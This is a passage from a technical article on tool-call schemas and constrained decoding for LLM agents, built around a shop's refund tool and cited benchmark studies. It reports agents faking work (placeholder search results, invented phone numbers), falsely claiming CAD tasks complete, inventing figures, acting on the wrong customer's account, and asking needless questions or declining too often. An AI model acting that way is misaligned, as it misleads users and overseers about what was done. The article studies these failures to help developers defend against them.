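The enum hurt the model that had been best at declining and helped the two that had been worst, so a developer can't tell whether an enum will reduce abstention without testing the model. Using PA-Tool's names in the enum brought Qwen2.5-3B back to 74.5%, still below its score without any constraint.

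### A schema that blocks every tool call

A schema can also prevent a model from calling tools at all. Many applications need the agent's final reply in JSON for another program to read, so developers attach a schema to the reply as well as to the tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) reports that an agent in production stopped searching the web when both the reply and the tools had schemas.

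They then tested six open-weight models on tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. All six called a tool in every run when given only tools, but never did when the reply schema was added. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model tested, called tools in both cases.

Li and colleagues traced the cause in SGLang, an engine for running models. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket, but a JSON object must start with a brace. The decoder applied the reply schema from the first token, so it set the probability of the angle bracket to zero and the model could not start a call.

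This explains why the models still called no tools when the prompt demanded a tool call, when the application set tool use to "required", or after training on 6,000 examples. Training changes the model's probabilities, but the decoder blocks the token after the model computes them.

The replies were valid JSON and sometimes looked like the result of real work. One model filled a field about a buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". Others returned empty lists, or set a `need_search` field to true without searching. An application that checked only the schema would have accepted all of these.

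Li and colleagues fixed the problem by running the model twice. In the first pass it calls tools without a reply schema, and in the second it writes the JSON reply without tools. Tool use returned to 100% and the replies still matched the schema, but the method needs another model call and a longer prompt. A grammar that accepted either a tool call or a JSON reply would also avoid the conflict.

The evidence is limited to five runs per model and condition, and the researchers traced the mechanism only for Qwen's tag. But a result of zero in every run is hard to attribute to chance. A developer can check for the same problem by sending one request that clearly needs a tool.

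### Escape options and their costs

The simplest remedy for an incomplete enum is to add a value such as `other` or `none`. This only partly works, because when the decoder blocks a value, it spreads that value's probability over all the remaining values in proportion, not just `other`. Suppose the model, after reading the new currency list, gives `GBP` 0.5, `other` 0.2, `USD` 0.2 and `EUR` 0.1. Blocking `GBP` leaves `other` and `USD` at 0.4 each and `EUR` at 0.2, so 60% of the calls still name a wrong currency.

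For currencies, it is better to list `GBP` too and have the server refuse it. The model can then write what the customer asked for, and the refusal message can include what to do next. Each refusal takes an extra call, and the tool's description has to list the currencies the shop can pay in, or the agent may promise a refund in pounds.

A nullable field lets the model write null when a value is unknown, but the parser has to handle the null. Null can also be ambiguous. A null address could mean that the customer wants no notice or that the address is unknown, which is why the refund tool has a separate `none` variant.

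Making a field nullable may reduce hallucination but increase omission. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes hallucination, where a model supplies a value the source does not contain, from omission, where it leaves out a value the source does contain. For a refund, omission is usually the safer mistake, because the server can request a missing address but cannot take back an email sent to a stranger.

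Escape values only help if the model uses them, and in Usman's test only GPT-5.5 and Opus did so reliably. Usman also ran five open-weight models with constrained decoding and included the escape values in the grammar. In 203 trials, the models never used one for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, usually after inventing everything else. Constrained decoding is probably not the main cause, since the same five models had invented answers in 82% to 100% of prose trials. Adding an escape value may therefore have no effect with a small model.

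A more explicit option is a variant that asks the user. The refund tool's `notice` argument could accept this:

```json
{ "kind": "ask_customer", "missing": "address" }
```

The server would then pay nothing, send nothing and tell the agent to ask for the address. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) uses a separate tool for this, `ask_user_for_required_parameters`. Its prompt tells the model to call it when a required value is missing or incomplete, such as an IP address with only two of its four parts.

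A model can often ask for missing information in ordinary text, but only before it starts writing a tool call. Once it starts, strict mode requires it to finish a valid call, and if the application forces a tool call on every turn, the model can't ask in text at all. An `ask_customer` variant in the schema lets the model ask after it has started the call, but only until it chooses another variant. If it writes `"kind": "email"` and then finds that it has no address, it can no longer switch to `ask_customer`.

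Asking takes the customer's time and delays the task. An agent that works through a queue overnight cannot ask, so it needs a variant that passes the case to a member of staff.

The last remedy is to let the model reason freely before the constrained part. *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that lets the model explain its reasoning briefly and then requires a final line with one of three values: `tool_call`, `request_for_info` or `cannot_answer`. These match the choices in the *When2Call* benchmark, on which Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) found that leading tool-calling models still had much room for improvement. A developer could apply the tool schema only if the final line is `tool_call`.

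The reasoning takes more tokens and time, and the model may not act on it. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B requests that lacked a required value. The model noticed the gap in 95% of its reasoning traces but asked the user about it in only 65% of its responses. In one case, it was asked to set up two-factor authentication but wasn't given a phone number. It ended its reasoning by deciding to ask for the number, but then called the tool with `+1234567890`.

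Training can narrow this gap. Lu and colleagues trained the model on pairs of similar situations that required different actions, such as calling a tool when a value was present and asking for the value when it was missing. When the model detected a missing value, it correctly asked for it 83.2% of the time, up from 68.8% before the training. When the value was available, the model chose the right tool 97.1% of the time, down from 97.7%. Most developers who use a commercial model cannot train it this way, so they still need the server to check the values.

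### When models decline too often

A model can also overuse an escape option. A router that always answers "None" would score 100% on requests without a suitable tool but would be useless. An agent that chooses `other` whenever a refund reason takes some thought would leave the shop with records that don't show why refunds were given, and one that asks about every detail would annoy customers who have already provided them.

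Agents ask unnecessary questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer for simulated users, recorded 609 agent questions. Of these, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about no requirement at all. Asking did not always help, because 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task.

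To detect overuse of the option to decline, a developer has to test both requests the agent should act on and requests it should decline. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs one of each, and its paired accuracy counts a pair only if the agent gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. Usman included a similar control, and all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly when the support ticket came with a transcript.

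The schema can also discourage overuse. The `ask_customer` variant has a `missing` field that names the value the agent needs. This field should be an enum of the values a customer can supply. If the agent asks for an address that the shop already has on file, the server can return that address instead of asking the customer.

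## Which wrong calls are still well formed

The refund schema now excludes contradictory calls and lets the agent ask for what it doesn't know, but the agent can still refund the wrong order. The schema's protection depends on what share of the agent's wrong calls are malformed, which differs widely between models and even between notations.

### The catch rate

The catch rate of a schema is the share of wrong calls that it rejects. If a caller makes several kinds of error, then

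catch rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where wᵢ is the proportion of the caller's errors that belong to kind i, and rᵢ is the proportion of those errors that the schema rejects. A developer can raise the r values with a better schema, but the w values depend on the caller.

Suppose the schema requires an order number to be "A-" followed by four digits. It rejects "A-104", which is missing a digit, but accepts a complete number for the wrong order. If 90% of one caller's errors are dropped characters and 10% are wrong orders, the schema catches 90% of them. If another caller has the opposite proportions, the same schema catches 10%.

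Language models tend to err like the second caller. Training makes a model produce text that is likely in its context, and in a conversation about refunds, another real order number is a likelier mistake than a random string. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), which presents the JarvisBench benchmark, describes this tendency in GPT-5.5. The model used its tools competently but returned plausible, wrong identifiers, such as the number of the wrong pull request (a proposed code change) for a function in the Python language, which has the same form as the right number.

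The same model can also have very different catch rates on the same requests. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) tested two diffusion language models, which draft many tokens at once and refine them over several steps. The models wrote calls in either JSON or Python for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares a model's calls with reference calls. The table shows the results on the benchmark's "live" part without constrained decoding. The last column divides the number of malformed calls by the number of wrong calls, counting every malformed call as wrong.

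| Model and notation | Wrong calls | Malformed calls | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, JSON | 36.1% | 13.3% | 37% |
| Dream-7B, Python | 77.6% | 64.0% | 82% |
| LLaDA-8B, JSON | 40.4% | 10.5% | 26% |
| LLaDA-8B, Python | 49.7% | 25.5% | 51% |

Dream-7B was much worse at writing calls in Python than in JSON. Its additional errors were errors of form, so the catch rate more than doubled. When Dang and Ermon enforced the schema, the model got 71.5% of calls right in JSON and 69.7% in Python, so about three in ten calls were still wrong in either notation.

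A high catch rate may therefore mean just that the model is bad at the notation. If a newer model stops making malformed calls, the catch rate falls to zero, even though the schema is the same and the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Counting rejected calls can also overstate what a schema catches, because some malformed calls are right in substance. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, 544 of one small model's 2,748 episodes with regrouped tools succeeded once the researchers executed its off-schema calls.

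### When enforcing the schema makes calls correct

Verma used the same leaderboard to test three open-weight models with and without constrained decoding. Each model received five sets of 40 requests that needed a call, and five more sets where the right response was to make no call.

| Model | Well formed, without and with the schema | Correct, without and with the schema | Correctly called nothing |
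|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% | 46.0% |

Enforcement made no difference to Llama and Mistral. They already wrote only well-formed calls, and around 45% of those calls were wrong.

For Qwen3-8B, enforcement made another 15.5% of calls well formed, but only another 5.5% correct. Verma suggests that the gain in correct calls came from calls that were right in substance but in a form the parser rejected, though the published results don't track individual calls. If enforcement didn't change the other calls, the remaining 10% went from malformed to well formed but wrong. Previously, a server would have rejected those calls and sent the model an error message, but with constrained decoding they run.

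The accuracy levels in this test are probably less reliable than the changes in accuracy. Dang and Ermon quote leaderboard scores of 84.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 88.6% for Qwen3-8B on the benchmark's "non-live" part, far above what Verma measured on one category of simple Python functions. Verma's setup or scoring may have been stricter.

The last column compares the models, not the two decoding conditions. Mistral called a tool for more than half of the requests that needed none, although it was almost as accurate as Llama when a call was needed. Those needless calls could all have passed a schema check. Constrained decoding can also make abstention rarer, as Lee's router tests showed. Verma excluded a fourth model because it wrote its calls in a format the parser could not read. The scorer counted those calls as abstentions, so the model appeared to abstain correctly 97.5% of the time.

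Enforcement looks much more useful in a study of smaller models. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters 14 tasks, such as filling in JSON, extracting data from a receipt and calling functions. Each model worked without constraints, with Outlines and with XGrammar. Both tools raised the share of valid outputs to 100% for every model. The table gives the results for XGrammar, where a content score of 1 is perfect:

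| Model | Valid output without constraints | Content score without constraints | Content score with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The receipt task shows why the scores rose. Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini extracted the correct prices but wrote them as text, such as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`, where the schema required numbers. Once the decoder blocked the quotation mark, they wrote the same prices as numbers, and their score on the task went from 0 to 1.

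One task required two calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without constraints. The schema allowed a list with a single call, because many requests need only one, so the incomplete answer was valid.

On the same task, Llama-3.2-1B with XGrammar made both calls, filled in every field, and received a perfect score. The body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring rule for function calls checked only that the model had chosen the right functions and supplied the required parameters. Much like the schema, it did not check whether the values made sense, so some of the scores in the table are probably too high.

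The two studies are consistent because their models made different kinds of errors. Chavan's small models often produced the right content in the wrong form, while Verma's Llama and Mistral made no errors of form that enforcement could correct. The scores in Chavan's table come from one deterministic run of each of 14 hand-designed tasks, so a single task changes the validity score by about seven percentage points.

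Knowing which model an agent uses is also not enough to predict its mix of errors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that most models tested on one set of Python functions consistently made wrong-value errors, but that Llama-3.1-8B made many type errors. In Verma's test, all of that model's calls were valid. A developer has to measure the mix of errors with the tools and prompts that the agent will use.

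### Fewer malformed calls but no more successes

A schema can also help before anything enforces it, because the model reads it as a description of the tool. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested this by describing the same tools in prose, in JSON Schema, and in the same JSON Schema with a structured error that named the faulty field after each invalid call. They generated the prose and the schemas from one master specification, so both contained the same rules.

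The agent had to diagnose software faults by searching logs, reading files and running tests, within a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. Sigdel and Baral counted invalid calls, execution failures and well-formed misuse, in which a valid call did not belong to any acceptable route to the solution. The averages per run were:

| Failure | Prose | Schema | Schema with structured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
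| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Execution failures | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Well-formed misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Total | 6.86 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

The schema reduced invalid calls by almost a third, but well-formed misuse more than tripled and the total hardly changed. The step limits explain much of this. They average seven steps, so the agent failed at nearly every step whichever description it had. Fewer invalid calls therefore left more steps for useless valid ones. The first row alone would make the schema look like a clear success.

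The agent never solved a task under any condition. It used one very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on eight tasks with three random seeds. The structured errors made no difference on average, but a model this weak may be unable to use them. The study therefore can't show whether schemas help a capable agent finish its work, though it does show that invalid calls can fall sharply without the agent solving more tasks.

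### Eight kinds of surviving error

Several kinds of wrong call pass a schema, and they differ in the information a program would need to detect them. The table gives an example of each kind from the shop.

| Error | Example | Why the schema accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent refunds order A-1034 instead of A-1043. | Both are valid order numbers. |
| Swapped fields of one type | A tool moves a payment between orders, and the agent reverses `from_order` and `to_order`. | Each field accepts any order number. |
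| Wrong unit or magnitude | The agent counts in cents and writes 2000 for a refund of 20 dollars. | Any positive number is valid. |
| Over-broad scope | One of five items arrived broken, and the agent refunds the whole order. | A full refund is a legal choice. |
| Wrong tool | The customer wants a replacement, and the agent issues a refund. | The schema describes refunds, not the customer's wishes. |
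| Missing or repeated call | The agent refunds one of two broken items, or refunds the same item again after a slow response. | The schema applies to one call at a time. |
| Right call at the wrong time | The agent refunds an order before cancelling its shipment. | The schema has no access to earlier calls. |
| Value in the wrong language | The agent records the reason as "beschädigt", but the shop's reports count only "damaged". | A free-text field accepts any language. |

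The first four are errors in the values. Dang and Ermon print three examples that their decoder allowed. In one, a user asked to set an air conditioner to cool mode and didn't mention a fan speed or a temperature. The model added the fan speed `HIGH` and a target of 24 degrees. The enum allows `HIGH`, but the reference answer has `MID` and no target temperature.

In another, a user who had spent $59.99 in San Francisco asked for the sales tax. The model gave the state but omitted the county and city, which were optional fields. Omitting an optional field often widens a call's scope in this way. If the refund tool had an optional list of items and refunded everything when the list was absent, omitting the list would refund the whole order.

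Their remaining example is less clearly a mistake. The user asked about the weather in Yosemite National Park, "which locates at Mariposa, CA". The model gave the location as `Yosemite National Park, Mariposa, CA`, and the benchmark marked this wrong because the expected value was `Mariposa, CA`. A real weather service might have accepted either. Benchmarks that require an exact match count such differences as errors, so their figures for wrong values include some harmless calls.

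Choosing the wrong tool often means calling one when none is suitable. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three fine-tuned models on requests that the available tool cannot handle. All their errors were needless calls to tools whose names or parameters overlapped with the request's wording. Asked to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas", for example, one model called `lawsuit_search`. Speech-based agents make the same mistake. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), Qwen3-Omni recognized 92.7% of the cases that needed a tool but only 43.9% of those that did not.

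Missing and repeated calls can outnumber malformed ones many times over. The same three fine-tuned models also handled 200 requests that each required several calls:

| Error | Share of requests, by model |
|---|---|
| Output that a program could not parse | 0%, 1% and 2% |
| Wrong number of calls, usually too few | 10%, 5.5% and 36% |
| Right number of calls, but a wrong function name or value | 10%, 10% and 7% |

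Providers' function-calling modes do not prevent these errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that models in these modes made the wrong number of calls an average of about 77.5 times on the Berkeley leaderboard's multiple-function tests, compared with 21 times for models that received only a prompt. The two groups may contain different models, so the comparison does not prove that the mode causes the errors.

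A timing error is a call that would have been right earlier or later. In *Agent Seer* (2026), which has a language model write test scenarios from tool specifications, 10% of the scenarios that used several tools had the calls in the wrong order. The household and app agents in *ACCORD* made a related mistake when they acted before getting the information they needed.

### Values in the wrong language

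An agent may understand a request in another language and still write a value the tool cannot use. *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam et al., 2026) translated requests from the Berkeley leaderboard into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but kept the tools and their expected values in English. Models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 usually understood the request and chose the right tool, but often copied a place name or other value in the user's language. A Chinese name for New York is a valid string, so a schema that requires only a string accepts it.

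To confirm the cause, Luo and colleagues made a second version of the requests that translated everything except the expected values, which stayed in English. This greatly reduced the errors, and GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-70B sometimes did at least as well as on the original English requests. Evidently, the models could read the other language, and most of their errors arose because the tools expected English values.

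The kind of error also varied with the language. Untranslated values were most common in Chinese, less common in Hindi and least common in Igbo, where a larger share of the errors came from misunderstanding the request. A check that rejected non-English text would therefore catch many of the errors in Chinese but fewer in Igbo, even with the same schema and model.

Translating every value would cause the opposite error. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) starts from the rule that a value taken from the user should stay in the user's language unless the tool's specification requires another. If a German customer dictates a message for a gift card, the agent should not translate it into English. Fields that need translation and fields that don't can both have the same string type, so someone has to state which language each field requires.

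### Argument errors in frontier models

Most of these studies tested small models, and larger ones make fewer errors of form. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, tested 57 models on 256 conversations modelled on real user logs. Each conversation contained four tasks, and the user often left out details mentioned earlier or changed the subject. No model completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the conversations. For four leading models from 2025, the failures were of these kinds:

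| Failure | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter type | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Hallucinated parameter | 10.8% | 8.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Wrong parameter value | 6.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Wrong tool or missing information | 13.1% | 19.6% | 7.8% | 24.1% |
| Redundant call | 31.7% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 17.8% |
| Other call error | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.5% | 10.2% |
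| Refusal | 22.8% | 20.7% | 37.7% | 20.8% |
| Stopping too early | 3.7% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5 failed 521 of the 1,024 tasks, and the percentages imply that only seven of those failures were type errors. A strict schema would also catch a hallucinated parameter if the model invented the field's name, but not if it invented only the value. Even counting the invented values that a schema would miss, hallucinated parameters and type errors together make up just 8% to 12% of each model's failures. Some of the other call errors may be malformed too, but refusals and early stops involve no call that a schema could reject.

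Strong models can also differ in how they fail. GPT-5's most common failure was a redundant call, while Grok-4's was choosing the wrong tool or acting without enough information. None of these mistakes can be detected from the form of a single call.

Speech does not change the overall pattern. In *From Text to Voice*, wrong values were Qwen3-Omni's most common error, at 39.5% of its failures. Missing, invalid or misassigned arguments accounted for another 14.6%, a higher share than for the other models. *Agent Seer* found a similar imbalance in its machine-written scenarios. Among the records with faulty arguments, the main problem was an inaccurate value in 223 cases, a wrong type in 31 and a wrong parameter name in 11.

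Some frontier models still make many errors of form, especially with unfamiliar tools. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tests agents on such tools at four increasing levels of difficulty. At the second level, GPT-5 left out a required parameter 8.7 times per task on average. It was also the only model that often wrote calls in the wrong format. A schema check would catch these errors, and strict mode would prevent them, so enforcement may help most when a tool is new to the model.

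Other comparisons give a different ranking. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which includes 372 recorded runs by three frontier models on scientific tasks, GPT-5.4 made far fewer errors than a Claude model, and most of its errors were in reasoning. Claude attempted more complex tool calls and failed more often in using the tools, with about 2.5 explicit errors per run. These tool failures include misread results as well as malformed calls, so a schema would have caught only some of them. JarvisBench found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reliably follow exact schemas, while GPT-5.5 failed mostly on exact details and on steps that could not be undone.

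In computer-aided design, an agent can produce a valid solid that is still the wrong part. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on creating three-dimensional parts. When they could not measure the result, the agents said they had finished in 153 of 156 attempts, but only about 98 of those parts passed every check. In 22 of the 55 false claims, the agent had produced a valid solid with the wrong features or dimensions. In the other 33, it must have failed to produce a valid solid. A check for valid geometry would therefore have caught 60% of the false claims and missed the other 40%.

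A wrong but well-formed call matters more if the agent does not notice the error. When commercial services failed silently in Li and Guo's tests, agents noticed a problem in 12% of cases and never repaired the call. In 41% of cases they told the user that nothing matching the request existed, and in another 12% they made up a figure. The conditions for such silent failures are common, since 40.1% of the 2,501 service descriptions that Li and Guo examined state at least one rule in prose that the schema leaves out.

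### How many bugs types catch in ordinary programs

Type checkers for human programmers also miss most of the errors that reach users. Gao, Bird and Barr, in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), measured this for JavaScript, a language that does not check types before a program runs. They randomly sampled 400 bugs that developers had reported and fixed in public GitHub projects. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix and added type annotations around the faulty lines. They then ran two type checkers, Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript, to see whether either would have reported the bug.

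Each checker detected 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, and together they detected 63. Of the bugs that both missed, 78% were failures to implement what the program was supposed to do, such as a wrong condition or a misunderstood requirement. The next largest category was strings with the wrong content, such as an incorrect web address. Like the wrong order number, these strings have the right type but refer to the wrong thing.

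Gao and colleagues consider 15% an underestimate of the benefit. Their sample contains only bugs that developers had committed to a public project, usually after testing and review. Programmers who use a type checker correct many other mistakes within seconds, and those never appear in a bug report. An agent's server log has a similar bias if it records only the calls that ran, because strict mode or an earlier validator will already have stopped the malformed ones.

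The figure also doesn't predict results for agents, because a programmer writes a function once and tests it, while an agent composes new arguments for every request, usually with nobody to review them. The comparison supports the narrower point that a type checker's catch rate depends on which errors remain when someone counts them.

Type checkers detect some bugs, but typed projects do not necessarily have fewer. A 2022 comparison of JavaScript and TypeScript applications, also titled *To Type or Not to Type*, found that bug fixes made up a larger share of the changes in the TypeScript projects (an average ratio of 0.206, against 0.126 in the JavaScript projects). Bugs in the TypeScript projects also took about a day longer to fix. The two groups may have differed in size, complexity or how carefully developers labelled fixes, so these results do not show that types cause bugs. Projects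 that made less use of `any`, the type that accepts every value, scored somewhat better on the study's other measures of quality.

The 2017 study includes a cleaner test of what a stricter type can do, because Microsoft released a new version of TypeScript during the study. The old version let almost any variable be null, meaning it held no value. The new one had an option that forbade this unless the programmer explicitly allowed it. Of the same 400 bugs, TypeScript could detect 38 with the old version and 60 with the new one.

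## Bringing more wrong calls within reach of the check

A schema accepts order A-1034 in place of A-1043 because the two numbers have the same form. A developer can often change the values, or ask for an extra one, so that the wrong call looks different from the right one. Each of these techniques catches one kind of error and leaves a similar one:

| Technique | An error it catches | An error it leaves |
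|---|---|---|
| Unit in the value | `2000 USD` for 20 dollars, because the decimals are missing | `200.00 USD` for 20 dollars |
| Prefixed identifier | A customer number in the order field | Another order's number |
| Check digit | One miscopied digit | A correctly copied number for the wrong order |
| Enum for the current customer | Another customer's order | The wrong one of this customer's orders |
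| Second field that must agree | An order that doesn't contain the broken item | The wrong one of two orders that both contain it |
| Opaque handle | A payment without a quote | A quote for the wrong order |

### Units, prefixes and check digits

The name `amount_cents` specifies the unit, but the field still accepts an amount in dollars. If the value includes the unit, the server can check it. For example, the schema could require a string with exactly two decimals and a currency code, such as `20.00 USD`. The server would then reject `2000 USD` from a model that counts in cents, and `1.250 EUR` from a model that copies the German customer's format. This check wouldn't work with a JSON number, because 20 and 20.00 are the same number.

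Prefixes show what kind of thing an identifier refers to. In *Choosing your ID type* (2022), Paul Asjes of Stripe explains that the payment company starts every identifier with a short code for its type. Asjes once saw a developer's program pass a customer identifier, which begins with `cus_`, where an account identifier beginning with `acct_` belonged, and the mistake was visible without looking anything up. Paddle, another payment company, publishes a pattern for each type, which a developer can use in the server's schema check. A transaction identifier, for example, is `txn_` followed by 26 lowercase letters or digits. If a tool moved money from an order to a gift card and the model swapped the two identifiers, the prefixes would reveal the mistake. They would not reveal a swap of `from_order` and `to_order`, since both values are orders.

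A check digit is an extra digit calculated from the others. The Luhn formula, which payment cards use, doubles every second digit, starting with the one just before the check digit, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The check digit then brings the sum of all the digits to a multiple of ten. For order 1043, doubling the 3 and the 0 gives 6 and 0, and adding the 4 and the 1 makes 11, so the check digit is 9 and the full number is A-10439. If the model swaps two digits and writes A-10349, the sum is 21 and the server rejects the call. The formula catches every single wrong digit and every swap of neighbouring digits except 0 and 9. However, about one random number in ten still passes.

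The full number of order 1034 is A-10348, so a model that picks that order and copies its number correctly also passes the check. Check digits therefore help more with customers who mistype a number than with models, which are more likely to give the number of another real order.

These checks detect values that don't fit, so they should run on the server after the model has finished writing. Constrained decoding would force the value to fit and hide the mistake. If a decoder enforced the check digit, a model that had written `A-1034` would have to add an 8, producing the valid number of the other order. A model about to put customer number C-2207 in the order field would have to start with `A-`, and A-2207 may be someone's order. Long identifiers like Paddle's reduce the danger, because one forged this way almost certainly refers to nothing.

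### An order number with eight digits

Checks that use the shop's records can catch more wrong order numbers. Suppose order numbers have eight digits, the shop has 40,000 orders, and the current customer has three of them. The table shows how often each kind of wrong number passes three checks, each stricter than the last.

| Error | Format: eight digits | Existence: the order is on file | Ownership: it belongs to this customer |
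|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 100% | 0.04% | 0.000003% |
| Another customer's order | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The wrong one of this customer's own orders | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Of the 100 million eight-digit numbers, 40,000 (0.04%) refer to an order, and three refer to one of this customer's orders.

The value of each check depends on which errors the agent makes. If 10% of its wrong order numbers are random, 30% belong to other customers and 60% belong to the right customer but the wrong order, the format check catches none of them, the existence check about 10% and the ownership check about 40%. These proportions are invented, but picking the wrong order from the right customer is probably a common error, because an agent often has only the current customer's orders in its context.

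The 0.04% figure also assumes that the wrong digits are random. If the shop numbers its orders consecutively from 10000001, changing one of the last four digits nearly always gives another existing order, and the existence check misses the error. The ownership check still catches most of these errors. Scattering the numbers at random makes the existence check effective again. It also makes the numbers harder to guess. Asjes argues against consecutive numbers for this security reason, since a user with the number 42 can assume that there is a user 41.

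### Enums built for one customer

The existence and ownership checks need a lookup, so they are not shape checks. A developer can turn the ownership check into one by looking up the customer's orders before the conversation and writing them into the schema:

```json
"order_id": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["48203917", "51770264", "60918835", "not_listed"]
}
```

An enum of all the shop's orders would be too long, but an enum of one customer's orders is short enough. With that enum in strict mode, the model can't name anyone else's order.

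The `not_listed` value is necessary because the customer may be asking about an order they placed without logging in. Without this value, the model would have to choose one of the three, and the ownership check would then approve the refund.

A separate list for every customer also requires a separate schema for each, and the delay while the provider compiles it makes this a poor fit for live chat. The application can instead give the model the list in a tool result and leave the ownership check to the server, which needs that check anyway in case the list is out of date. Session-specific enums work better when many sessions share the same list, such as the warehouses that one team is allowed to use.

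### A second field that must agree

None of these checks helps the agent choose among the customer's own orders. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks with confusable targets, such as emailing "Alex" when several people have that name. The agents always chose the right tool, but with methods that acted directly, they used it on the wrong person, document or record in 24% to 26% of runs. Babu and Indukuri then added a gate that blocked each action until the agent had resolved its target. This eliminated the wrong targets, but the agents completed fewer tasks directly because they stopped to ask. The tasks were designed to be confusing, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

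A second field can catch some of these errors without a question. Suppose the customer's three orders are for a lamp, a kettle and a set of mugs, and the refund tool requires the item as well as the order number. If the customer reports a broken lamp and the agent enters "lamp" with the kettle's order number, the server finds no lamp in that order and rejects the call. The contradiction between the two fields reveals the mistake, as it did with the old `full` flag.

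This works only if the two values come from different sources. If the agent opens the kettle order and copies both the number and the item from it, the values will match and the shop will refund the kettle. The second value should therefore come from what the customer said.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a check using tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The benchmark's lookup tool finds a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 retail tasks and ran them with 13 agents. When the lookup returned the second customer first, the agents changed that person's account in 25.8% of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about one conversation in five.

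They then compared other ways for the lookup to handle the two matches. The simulated user knew their own street address and gave it when asked. The table averages over which customer came first:

| What the lookup returns | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
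| Every match, with the street partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No account until the user's street matches one | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With only one matching customer, the agents completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the street check did not measurably reduce completion. Masking looks almost as good, but the agents often read out both masked addresses so that the user could choose. They told the user the other customer's street name in almost two thirds of the conversations where this was possible.

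The two zeros follow from the design, because the agent never receives the other account's identifier and the simulated user always tells the truth. A real customer might lie. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a lookup works for anyone who knows the street, so a shop still needs to authenticate its customers.

### Tokens that only another tool can issue

The street check also controls the order of the agent's actions, since the agent can't change an account before the lookup has returned its identifier. A developer can use the same idea to prevent calls at the wrong time. The refund tool could become two tools:

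- `quote_refund` takes the order, the refund and the notice, runs every check, and returns a summary with a random `quote_id`.
- `pay_refund` takes only the `quote_id`.

The `quote_id` is an opaque handle, an identifier that the system issues and the model passes back. If it contains 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the model cannot guess a valid one and has to request a quote before it can pay. The model also can't change the amount between the two calls, because `pay_refund` has no amount field.

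This is the tool-call version of King's guarded constructor. Only `quote_refund` creates a valid quote, and `pay_refund` accepts nothing else. Inside a program, a type checker can enforce such a rule. Across the JSON boundary, the token is ordinary text, and the model that invented the phone number `+1234567890` could just as easily write `quote_123`. A pattern can show only that a token looks right, so the server has to verify it:

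```python
def pay_refund(quote_id, session):
    quote = QUOTES.get(quote_id)
    if quote is None or quote.customer != session.customer:
        raise InputError("quote_id: not found. Call quote_refund first.")
    if quote.expires_at < now():
        raise InputError("quote_id: expired. Call quote_refund again.")
    if not QUOTES.mark_used(quote_id):
        raise InputError("quote_id: already used. Do not retry.")
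    pay(quote.payment)
```

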